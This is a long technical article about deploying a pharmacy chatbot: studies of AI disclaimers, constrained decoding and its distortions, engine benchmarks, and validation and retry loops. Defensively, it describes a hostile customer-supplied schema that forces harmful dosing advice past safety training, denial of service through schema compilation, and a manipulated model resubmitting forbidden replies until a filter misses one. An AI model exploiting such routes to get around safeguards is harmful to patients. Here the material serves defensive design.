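Even if the model's free text doesn't hide or contradict a required notice, the notice is useful only if it changes what someone does. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and distinguished three steps that studies often run together: suspecting that a reply is wrong, checking it, and choosing whether to let it affect a decision. Most of the studies measured only the last step. Of the interventions they reviewed, general warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects.

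Most people seem to notice a plain label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot. Of those who were first shown a label saying it was AI, 97.8% later remembered the label. Of those shown a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, fewer (79.1%) remembered it, although it did make the chatbot less persuasive.

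Yet 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also reported seeing one, so an operator should not count on customers to tell a genuine notice from an imitation. People may also have learned little from the AI label, since 98% of those without it knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

Getting people to act differently is harder. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases with two possible diagnoses each. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half the students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the trial can't rule out that the warning halved or doubled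 the odds. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier research, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. Customers with no medical training may be less guarded.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested almost the same warning on a general American sample. The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups, most of whom read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics. Adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article did not significantly change how much readers relied on the article's claims, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect by nearly six to one. A longer passage explaining why AI systems produce falsehoods lowered readers' trust in AI, but not their reliance on the article.

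Making people acknowledge a warning may not help, since they can click a box without reading it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to dismiss a pop-up before editing an AI-written paragraph expressing their views, and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some pop-ups warned that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. In a comparison group without pop-ups, 23.1% edited the AI's paragraph and 57.8% preferred it to their own. None of the warnings changed either figure significantly.

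The best result for a fixed notice comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Its 400 participants answered difficult logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. For one group, the advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. For cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, the researchers divided the rate at which people followed correct advice by the rate at which they followed incorrect advice. A ratio of 1 means people could not tell the two apart.

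| Logic questions | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

The improvement in the ratio was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it was one of a dozen such comparisons. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio. Each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message for months may learn to ignore it.

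There is little evidence that a better position or bolder type would solve the problem. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice, including medical passages with the line "This is general information, not medical advice." On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence on them 3.23 when it was in small type at the end, 3.40 in bold and 3.26 in a banner at the top. The differences were not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. The measure is also doubtful, because people rated the disclaimer's influence 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Some participants took the warnings about AI as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more.

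Some laws now require regular reminders that a chatbot is not human. A February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, argues that these reminders could worsen the distress of isolated people who use chatbots as companions. The paper did not test this in an experiment.

More specific messages have done better. In a second experiment with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues added a short passage after the misleading article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. Readers then relied on the article less, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. The pharmacy cannot write such a correction in advance because it doesn't know which replies will be wrong.

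The pharmacy can, however, write a notice about the errors its assistant tends to make. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. If testing showed that the pharmacy's model often overlooked interactions between medicines, the notice could add, "This assistant can miss dangerous combinations of medicines. Tell a pharmacist everything you take." Code can add those sentences to every reply as reliably as the old ones, and they give the customer who takes warfarin a specific reason to talk to the pharmacist.

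## Forcing structure while the model writes

Code can add the pharmacy's notice, but the model has to choose the urgency label because that requires judging the customer's case. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing any label other than the three permitted.

### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

The operator starts with a schema. Providers mostly accept schemas for JSON, a plain-text notation that puts named fields in braces and quotation marks. The pharmacy's schema would look like this:

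```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": {"type": "string"},
    "urgency": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["self-care", "see a pharmacist", "emergency"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["answer", "urgency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`enum` lists the permitted values. For example, the reply `{"answer": "Please ask at the counter.", "urgency": "see a pharmacist"}` fits the schema.

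A program called an engine compiles the schema into a form it can follow one step at a time, often a finite automaton. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite automaton as a set of states with one starting state, some accepting states, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. A text is valid if reading it from the starting state can end in an accepting state. Because the number of states is fixed, an automaton cannot track brackets nested to unlimited depth. Schemas that allow such nesting need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves. Among open-source engines, Outlines uses automata and XGrammar uses grammars.

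The engine then takes part in every step of generation. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the loop:

1. The engine updates its state to reflect the text so far.
2. It works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply.
3. Once the model has computed its probabilities, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
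4. It draws a token as usual, and the loop repeats until it draws the special token that ends the reply.

If *V* is the set of permitted tokens, step 3 replaces the model's probability $P(i)$ with

$$q(i) = \frac{P(i)}{\sum_{j \in V} P(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in V, \qquad q(i) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Engineers call this masking.

### The urgency label, token by token

Suppose the model has finished answering the customer who takes warfarin, and the text now ends with `"urgency": "`. The probabilities below are invented.

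| Label so far | The model's candidates | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "see" 48%, "self" 24%, "prob" 20%, "emer" 8% | "see" 60%, "self" 30%, "emer" 10% |
| see | "a" 70%, "your" 30% | "a" 100% |
| see a | "pharmac" 60%, "doctor" 40% | "pharmac" 100% |
| see a pharmac | "ist" 97%, "y" 3% | "ist" 100% |
| see a pharmacist | closing quotation mark 90%, "today" 10% | closing quotation mark 100% |

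The token "prob", which would have started "probably fine", had a 20% probability. Masking removes it and rescales the remaining 80%, which raises "see" from 48% to 60%. Once the software draws "see", only one label is possible, so the model's probabilities no longer affect which label it writes.

Real tokens make the bookkeeping harder, because model developers fix the vocabulary before training, without regard to anyone's schema. A token might contain only part of a label, such as "se", which begins two of the three labels. Another might run past the end of a label and include the closing quotation mark and brace. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that engines handle this by keeping two records. A parser tracks which symbols of the grammar are complete, and a lexer tracks the characters of the symbol in progress. After "se", the parser's record is unchanged,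 but the lexer has ruled out "emergency". Testing every token in a large vocabulary at every step would be slow, so several engines do most of this work in advance and look up the result.

### What the guarantee covers

The engine allows a token only if the reply can still be completed validly, and it allows the end-of-reply token only when the text is already valid. Any reply that ends with that token therefore fits the schema. This guarantee does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds even for an untrusted model. For example, if the schema allows three labels, a manipulated model can still choose the wrong one, but it cannot output a fourth.

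The argument assumes that the reply ends. Dang and colleagues point out that a model could keep writing permitted opening braces until it reaches its token limit. OpenAI describes a similar failure in JSON mode, an older feature that ensures valid JSON but not any particular schema. If the developer forgets to ask for JSON in the instructions, the model may produce blank space until it runs out of tokens.

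An engine can prevent this by permitting only tokens that leave enough room to finish. Dang and colleagues tested such an engine on requests for function calls in JSON, with a limit of 128 tokens. It met the constraint every time, while ordinary masking did so in about 95% of cases. Generation took 10% longer than without any constraint, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking. At the pharmacy, an engine like this might have to cut off a long answer mid-sentence, but it would always leave room for the label.

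Operators who call a provider's model depend on the provider's engine and its documented exceptions. OpenAI's guide to its Structured Outputs feature (as of August 2026) and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* (as of October 2026) compare as follows:

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | Reply may not fit the schema | Reply may not fit the schema |
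| The reply reaches the token limit | Reply may be incomplete | Reply may be incomplete |
| Capital letters in listed or constant values | No exception stated | Not guaranteed |
| The schema limits the range of a number | Supported | The service rejects the request |

Anthropic's API returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful reply. Code that checks only for errors would try to parse the refusal as an answer and a label, so it needs to check the stop reason first.

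Anthropic's engine doesn't enforce string lengths either. A request that sets a length limit fails with an error, although Anthropic's Python library can convert some unsupported schemas before sending them and check the reply afterwards. Anthropic also warns that the engine doesn't support patterns with large repetition ranges, so a developer can't rely on a pattern that counts words to limit the answer to 150 words. The pharmacy's code therefore still has to cut long answers.

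The exception for capital letters matters most for required wording. In Anthropic's example, a schema lists "Conversation topic 3", but the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" with no error. The pharmacy could also receive "see a Pharmacist". Its code should ignore capitalization when comparing the label with the three permitted ones, then display its own copy of the matching label.

An operator could try to force the notice in the same way, by adding a field whose only permitted value is the notice's fourteen words. But Anthropic's engine might change a capital letter, and a refusal or token limit could remove the notice altogether. Adding the notice in code avoids these failures and does not depend on the provider, so exact required wording belongs in code.

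A schema also cannot ensure that any of the permitted values fits the input. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema, so it can make up values when the input is unrelated to the fields. For example, a customer's question about opening hours will get one of the three urgency labels even though none fits. The operator can tell the model which label to use in such cases, or add a fourth label for them.

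### How masking changes the odds

Masking can also turn a good judgement into a bad label. Suppose a customer describes chest pain, and the model begins the label with "see" 90% of the time and "emergency" 10% of the time. After "see", it nearly always continues with "a doctor at once", and continues with "a pharmacist" only 1% of the time. After "emergency", it always stops, which is valid.

With masking, the software draws "see" 90% of the time and the engine then forces "a pharmacist", so nine in ten customers with chest pain get the label "see a pharmacist". Without masking, the model would almost always have referred them to a doctor or flagged an emergency.

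If the model wrote freely, it would produce "see a pharmacist" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "emergency" with probability 0.1, for a total of 0.109. If the operator then kept only these valid labels, 0.009/0.109 = 8.3% of them would be "see a pharmacist" and 91.7% would be "emergency".

Masking goes wrong because it asks only whether a token *could* lead to a valid reply, and ignores how likely the model is to produce one afterwards. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let $h$ be the probability that the model, writing freely from this point, ends with a valid reply, and let $h(v)$ be the same probability after it has added token $v$. The undistorted probability of $v$ is then

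$$P(v \mid \text{valid}) = P(v)\,\frac{h(v)}{h}$$

For "see", this is 0.9 × 0.01/0.109, or 8.3% again. $h$ is hard to compute exactly because that requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

Özgü and colleagues show the same effect with strings of five binary digits. Their grammar permits 00000 and any string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If a model assigns equal probability to all strings, it should produce each valid one 1/17 of the time. With masking, it begins with 0 half the time and can then only complete 00000, so it produces that string half the time. Geng and colleagues describe a model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that permits only digits. When the engine blocks the comma, the model may write a zero instead and end up with "890000".

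The distortion is small when the model would rarely break the format anyway. If the model alone would write a valid label 99% of the time, masking can move any label's probability by at most one percentage point from its undistorted value. Neither masking nor the exact correction makes a valid label less likely than it would be from the model alone, so the two can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 1%.

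Operators can easily remedy this by listing the permitted labels in the model's instructions as well as in the schema. (Anthropic automatically adds an explanation of the format to the instructions.) It also helps to choose labels that no plausible wrong answer would begin with. If the schema used "pharmacist" instead of "see a pharmacist", a model about to recommend a doctor would be unlikely to start writing that label. The code could still show customers the full label.

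### Methods that correct the distortion

Grammar-aligned decoding methods try to reproduce the model's own distribution over valid replies. The simplest method is to let the model write freely and discard invalid replies until a valid one appears. This reproduces the distribution exactly, but the chest pain example would take about nine attempts on average, and a complicated schema might take thousands.

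Dang and colleagues build on sequential Monte Carlo, a method that writes several partial replies in parallel and compares them as it goes. For example, 100 partial labels for the customer with chest pain might include 90 that begin with "see" and 10 that are "emergency". At the next step, each "see" gets a weight of 0.01, because the model gives the only permitted continuation a probability of 1%. Each "emergency" keeps a weight of 1. The software then draws 100 new copies in proportion to these weights, so about 8 begin with "see" and 92 are "emergency". The method can't make this correction with a single partial reply, because it has no others to compare it with.

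To reduce the number of partial replies needed, Dang and colleagues train a small statistical model to imitate the language model and estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. On function calls with 16 partial replies, this raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.5%. The smallest version they tested roughly tripled the time per token. On a task of turning questions into database queries, the method scored 56.2% with one partial reply, below the 59.8% for ordinary masking. With four partial replies, it was ahead, at 67.9% against 65.4%.

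Özgü and colleagues found an approximation that takes less compute. They had a model write 1,000 samples for each grammar, recorded the state of the parser and lexer at every step, and noted whether each finished sample was valid. They then trained a simple regression to predict validity from those states and the next token. During generation, the engine multiplies each permitted token's probability by the regression's prediction, which approximates $h(v)$.

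They tested this on 14 small grammars and measured how far the output was from the model's own distribution over valid replies. The regression came closer than ordinary masking on 12 of them. It was also slightly faster, at 2.5 seconds per reply against 3.0, because masking sometimes made the model's outputs longer. An older method that learns by repeated sampling took 16.6 seconds. The regression also came closer than masking on three of four database queries. These grammars have little in common with a customer service schema, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

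*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model instead of changing how its output is sampled. During training, the model writes under the mask and is rewarded for the finished reply, so it can learn to avoid openings that the mask would turn into bad answers. Operators who call another company's model can't use any of the quicker methods, so their practical options are well-chosen labels and clear instructions.

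### Which schemas engines support, and how fast they run

The guarantee also depends on the engine enforcing the whole schema. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 schemas, mostly from real software projects, and tested four open-source engines and the OpenAI and Google services. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of those led to a valid reply in one attempt. The table covers their function-call schemas and their "hard" GitHub schemas, which have between 100 and 500 fields each.

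| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | GitHub hard: accepted | GitHub hard: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google Gemini | 86% | 86% | (under 1%) | (omitted) |

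The open-source engines ran with a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and had 40 seconds to compile each schema and another 40 to generate a reply. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts. The two commercial services used their own models, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of the open-source engines. The results date from early 2025, and developers have changed these engines since.

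OpenAI's service accepted few of the hard schemas, but its replies to those it accepted were valid. For an operator who needs a guarantee, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and enforcing only part of it, because the error appears during development, while a missing constraint may go unnoticed until much later. Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on an official test suite that covers 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance, but it let invalid replies through in 38, compared with 1 for Guidance.

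The pharmacy's schema, with two fields and one short list, is easy for any of these engines to enforce. Operators with more elaborate schemas should also have a validator check the finished reply.

Masking can slow generation down or speed it up. On the function-call schemas, the model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without masking, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance saves time by skipping the model whenever the schema allows only one continuation, as with "a pharmacist" after "see". Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile a typical function-call schema before starting. Anthropic's service compiles a schema the first time it receives it, which delays that reply, and keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use.

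### Whether a forced format harms reasoning

A valid reply can still contain a worse answer than the model would have given in free text. Models often work through a problem in the text they write, and a schema can prevent this. If the pharmacy's schema put the label first, the model would have to choose it before writing anything about the customer's case.

The order of the fields therefore matters. OpenAI's service writes them in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic's service writes the required fields first, then the optional ones, so marking the answer as optional would move it after the label.

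Researchers disagree about how much harm forced formats do and where it comes from. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats including JSON. To find the source of the harm, they compared free text with output where the format was only requested and output where masking also enforced it. Across six open models, requesting the format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 already showed it when the format was only requested.

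*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with three open models. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point loss in accuracy to a 3.4-point gain. Masking then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. An early Qwen result showed a much larger loss only because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

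Geng and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B but found no drop in accuracy. On three reasoning tasks, the model scored the same or up to 3.7 points higher with each of the four open-source engines than without one. Their schema put a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, which let the model reason before answering. Differences in schemas, prompts and tasks may well explain why the same model lost 25 points in one experiment and gained in another, so a single figure for masking's effect on accuracy would mean little.

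Results for GPT-4o-mini on hard mathematics problems support the idea that room to reason matters most. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that the model solved 60% of the problems when it could reason in free text. JSON mode lowered this by 9 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant, while detailed instructions to write JSON lowered it by 26 points. Forcing the model to reply with a function call reduced accuracy to 10%. In that mode, it filled in the function's inputs without writing any reasoning first.

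Small models may suffer more from forced structure. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a rigid schema can use up a substantial part of the capacity of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. These models may then produce wrong answers in a valid schema, which software that checks only the form will accept.

Newer commercial models did much better in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano performed almost as well on average when asked for a format, and sometimes better. Using masking to enforce JSON didn't lower their average performance either. But when the engine forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, another notation for structured text, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly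 on JSON.

The best-supported remedy is to leave the reasoning unconstrained and force only the final reply. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with the open models. In one, the model answered in free text, and a second call put the answer into the required format. Relative to a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the scratchpad didn't help with writing tasks.

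Some current services already work this way. Anthropic's engine constrains only the model's final reply, not its reasoning, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that developers can't switch that model's reasoning off. For an operator who uses such a model with a simple JSON schema, the loss is probably small. Anthropic warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may trigger a refusal, so adding a "reasoning" field to the schema, as Geng and colleagues did, could backfire. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

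The pharmacy can test this on its own model by running a few hundred realistic questions with and without the engine and having a pharmacist compare the labels.

### When a provider withdraws a feature

Before providers offered constrained decoding, developers forced structure in other ways, some of which no longer work. One was prefilling, in which the caller writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. If the caller supplied `{"answer": "`, the model could not open with "Sure, here is your answer". Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique for enforcing JSON. Prefilling guaranteed only the text the caller supplied.

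Anthropic dropped prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from a company that makes software for building AI agents, confirms that later Claude models do not support it either. Before Agno changed its software, conversations that ended with a partial reply caused malformed requests or failed silently. An operator who used prefilling to start each reply with a notice would have needed another method when switching to these models.

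Forced tool calls followed. A tool is a function that the developer describes to the model, with a schema for its inputs. Developers could force the model to call a particular tool and use the inputs it generated as a structured reply. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, reject such requests with an error, as does Opus 5.5. Anthropic tells developers to use structured outputs or its "strict" tools instead. Both enforce a schema by constrained decoding, which gives a stronger guarantee than prefilling did, but developers still had to rewrite code that had worked for years.

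A model's features may also depend on where the operator buys it. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic offers structured outputs only through an older integration, for Opus 4.6 and some earlier models. Structured outputs can also conflict with other features. Anthropic's models can cite the documents they draw on, which would suit a pharmacy supplying medicine leaflets, but the service rejects requests that combine citations with a JSON schema.

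An operator who runs an open model can keep the same engine as long as it is useful. Everyone else should keep the code for requesting a structure in one place and retest it before each model change.

### Why the operator should write the schema

An engine enforces whatever schema it receives, so its guarantee is only as trustworthy as whoever wrote the schema. If the pharmacy's proxy layer forwards any schema from a customer's browser, someone could send one whose only permitted answer is "Our pharmacists recommend ten tablets an hour", and the engine would force the model to write it. The model's safety training may not help, because masking removes the words the model would have used to object. Anthropic lets a refusal override the schema, but not every engine does. An outsider could also remove "emergency" from the list of labels.

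Compiling a schema can also take a lot of time and memory. Dang and colleagues give an example in which a reply must contain at least one of several pairs of fields. The size of one common type of automaton grows exponentially with the number of pairs. When they tried to build that type for a database query language, the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic protects its service by limiting schemas to 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types, and by stopping compilation after 180 seconds. If an engine has no similar limits, a stranger could tie up the server with one request.

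Anthropic tells developers not to put protected health information in schemas, because it stores schemas separately from messages, for up to 24 hours after their last use, and without the same safeguards. The pharmacy might do so while trying to stop the model from naming the wrong medicine, by building a separate schema for each customer with that customer's prescriptions as the permitted values of a field. The schema with three urgency labels is the same for every customer, so it contains no one's health information.

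## Checking, retrying and streaming replies

Constrained decoding has to run inside the software that serves the model. A proxy layer that has access only to text can use the simpler method of checking the finished reply, blocking it if it breaks a rule, and prompting the model again.

### The retry loop

Suppose the pharmacy's provider offers no constrained decoding, so the layer just asks for the answer and the urgency label in JSON. When a reply arrives, the code works through five steps:

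1. It parses the reply, which means turning the text into named fields. A reply that opens with "Sure, here is your answer" fails at this point.
2. A validator checks that both fields are present, that there are no others, that the label is one of the three permitted, and that the answer has at most 150 words.
3. If the reply passes, the code puts the fields in the template and sends the result.
4. If the reply fails, the code calls the model again, usually with a description of the error.
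5. After a set number of failures, the code sends a fixed fallback reply.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) includes code for a loop that retries when a reply fails validation. It allows three retries after the first attempt and gives the model the validation errors each time. The loop stops at once if the provider's service returns an error. The function returns either a validated object or nothing, so the calling program has to supply the fallback. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) uses a similar loop for clinical data, with a validator that also checks medical code formats, numeric ranges and safety flags. The paper limits the loop to three rounds and proposes that a person review any remaining errors.

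Every reply that leaves the loop either passed the validator or is the fallback. The operator can check once, before launch, that the fallback also passes. If it does, no invalid reply reaches a customer, even if the model is untrusted. The code should send the fields it validated instead of the model's original text, because another program might parse that text differently.

The loop cannot guarantee a useful answer. A manipulated model could write nonsense every time, and every customer would then get the fallback. It could also write "Ibuprofen is fine" with the label "self-care", which would pass the check on the first try.

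### Why retries fail together

The benefit of retrying is easy to overestimate when some prompts fail on every try. Suppose 98% of the pharmacy's prompts produce a valid reply with probability 0.99 on each try, and the other 2% never do. A single try fails 2.98% of the time. If each try failed independently at that rate, three tries in a row would fail about 0.003% of the time. The actual rate is about 2%, because retrying doesn't help the prompts that never produce a valid reply.

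| Tries allowed | Prompts still failing | Prediction if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98% | 2.98% |
| 2 | 2.01% | 0.089% |
| 3 | 2.00% | 0.003% |

In a million prompts, that is about 20,000 fallbacks instead of 26.

Real prompts don't divide so neatly into two groups. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses repeated attempts at benchmark problems whose difficulty varies. For any one problem that the model can sometimes solve, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. The average over all problems can shrink far more slowly, because the hardest ones come to dominate the failures. For example, if the success rates *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* tries is

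$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, nine tries leave 10% of problems unsolved. A problem with a 50% success rate would remain unsolved after nine tries only 0.2% of the time. The paper proves more generally that, for large *k*, the share of problems left unsolved after *k* tries falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$ if and only if the density of success rates *p* near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. An even spread corresponds to *b* = 1.

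Format errors seem to repeat on retries. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that small models followed a schema between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time. The failures were stable across repeated sampling, with three runs at each of three temperatures. A typical failure was writing a number as text, such as "4.98" instead of 4.98. Two constrained decoding engines, Outlines and XGrammar, raised schema compliance to 100% on the same tasks.

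An operator can estimate how much retries will help by sending each failed prompt 20 more times. Sending many different prompts once each gives only the first row of the table.

### Retrying with and without an explanation

A plain retry discards the invalid reply and sends the same request again. As mentioned earlier, this simple method preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid replies. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* contrasts that advantage with the computation wasted on discarded replies.

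In the earlier chest pain example, 89.1% of the model's labels were invalid, 0.9% were "see a pharmacist" and the rest were "emergency". With a limit of three tries, all three fail 71% of the time (0.891³), and the customer gets the fallback.

Plain retries also need some randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model will mostly write the same invalid reply again.

A retry with feedback adds the error to the model's input, so the next reply comes from a different distribution. Suppose that after feedback that the label must be one of the three, the model picks "emergency" 60% of the time and "see a pharmacist" 40%. One retry then always produces a valid label, but the share of customers with chest pain who get "see a pharmacist" is 0.9% + 89.1% × 40%, or about 37%. The feedback removes the fallbacks but makes the valid labels less accurate. An error message that also explained when to use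 each label would probably produce better ones.

The example exposes a fault in the stock reply suggested earlier, which was "I could not answer that. Please ask at the counter" with the label "see a pharmacist". Prompts that fail repeatedly differ systematically from the rest and may include the most urgent ones. The pharmacy's fallback reply should therefore tell anyone with chest pain, trouble breathing or heavy bleeding to call the emergency number, and send everyone else to the counter.

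The content of an error message can matter more than the number of retries. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on 15 games. With four calls per game, each model's success rate was 47 percentage points higher when errors arrived as labelled fields than when it got the raw error message. With raw messages, Qwen stayed at 4 games out of 15 and Llama at 2, even as the limit rose to eight calls. Qwen did about as well with the same repair information in ordinary prose as with labelled fields, so the benefit seems to come from the information and not from its layout. The pharmacy's message should name the field, quote the wrong value and list the permitted ones.

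The same paper shows that feedback doesn't help when the loop's checks miss a fault. On 15 programming tasks, Qwen's first answer always passed the one test the loop could run, so the loop never triggered a repair, even if the code had other faults. The pharmacy's loop likewise accepts an urgency label that is wrong but permitted.

### Retrying compared with constrained decoding

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who also wrote *The Format Tax*, compared the two methods in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. They tested 9,558 real schemas from Geng and colleagues' collection and measured coverage, the share of schemas for which a method produced a valid reply. Checking replies and returning the errors to the model achieved about 95% coverage, while coverage with popular constrained decoders was as low as 50%. The retries typically added one to three seconds.

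| Model | Provider's constrained output | Plain retries | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% (1.7 s) | 86%, rising to 94% (4.1 s) | 86%, rising to 94% (3.6 s) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% (1.9 s) | 91%, rising to 97% (3.2 s) | 91%, rising to 98% (3.1 s) |

The rising figures compare the first attempt with the last, after up to five retries. These retries were far from independent. GPT-5 nano failed on 14% of schemas at first and still failed on 6%, or more than 500 of the 9,558, after retrying. If six attempts had each had an independent 14% chance of failing, fewer than one schema in 100,000 would have failed all six.

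In runs where the models could reason first, feedback helped mainly with difficult schemas. On the largest schemas from GitHub, GPT-5 nano reached 86.6% with plain retries, 92.1% with feedback and 9.5% with OpenAI's constrained output. On simple function calls, it reached 98.8% with either plain retries or feedback and 97.0% with constrained output.

Lee and colleagues trace the gap partly to rules that grammars cannot express or engines don't support, such as "if this field is present, that one must be too" or a maximum value for a number. An ordinary validator can easily check these rules. The gap probably overstates the problem for most operators, because the benchmark counts an obscure schema as heavily as a common one. Models have also seen a lot of JSON in training, and Lee and colleagues expect constrained decoding to remain useful for unfamiliar notations and for services where the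 delay would be unacceptable.

Neither figure measures whether the fields contain the right answer. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a study of electronic circuits designed by models, describes a model that replied in Spanish prose that it was an assistant specialising in electronics. Constrained decoding would have forced it to write JSON, but not necessarily the circuit the user wanted. The study treats the two methods as complementary, since a grammar can't express a requirement such as "node 3 must connect to a second pin".

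If its provider offers constrained decoding, the pharmacy can also combine that with the loop. The engine can enforce the three labels, and the loop can handle overlong answers, refusals and replies that hit the token limit.

### Guard, a proxy that asks for repairs

Guard, the proxy that Kocoń and colleagues built for their Polish models, applies the loop to content as well as form. It runs on Guardrails AI, an open-source framework for attaching validators to a model. In its synchronous mode, Guard waits for the whole reply and runs every check on it. If a check fails, Guard prompts the model to revise or remove the offending passage, then checks the revised reply before sending it. The operator can choose to have Guard send a fixed text instead.

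The checks include lists of forbidden words and patterns, and three classifiers trained on Polish text to detect harmful, erotic and aggressive content. Another component replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders before filtering and repair.

An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items for the system, 1,000 forbidden and 600 allowed. Guard's accuracy was 94% on both neutral and adversarial prompts. Its recall on adversarial prompts was 0.92, which suggests it missed about 8% of the cases it should have caught. Kocoń and colleagues report that Guard cut violations by an order of magnitude and kept 94% helpfulness on harmless queries. These results are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much the repair step contributed.

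Repair prompts give a model more chances to get a forbidden reply past a fallible check. Suppose a filter misses 5% of forbidden replies, and a manipulated model writes a new forbidden version after each rejection. If the misses are independent, at least one of four attempts gets through 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). An exact check misses nothing, so the pharmacy can retry freely after a format error. But it should send the fallback as soon as a content filter rejects a reply, at least if it doesn't trust the model.

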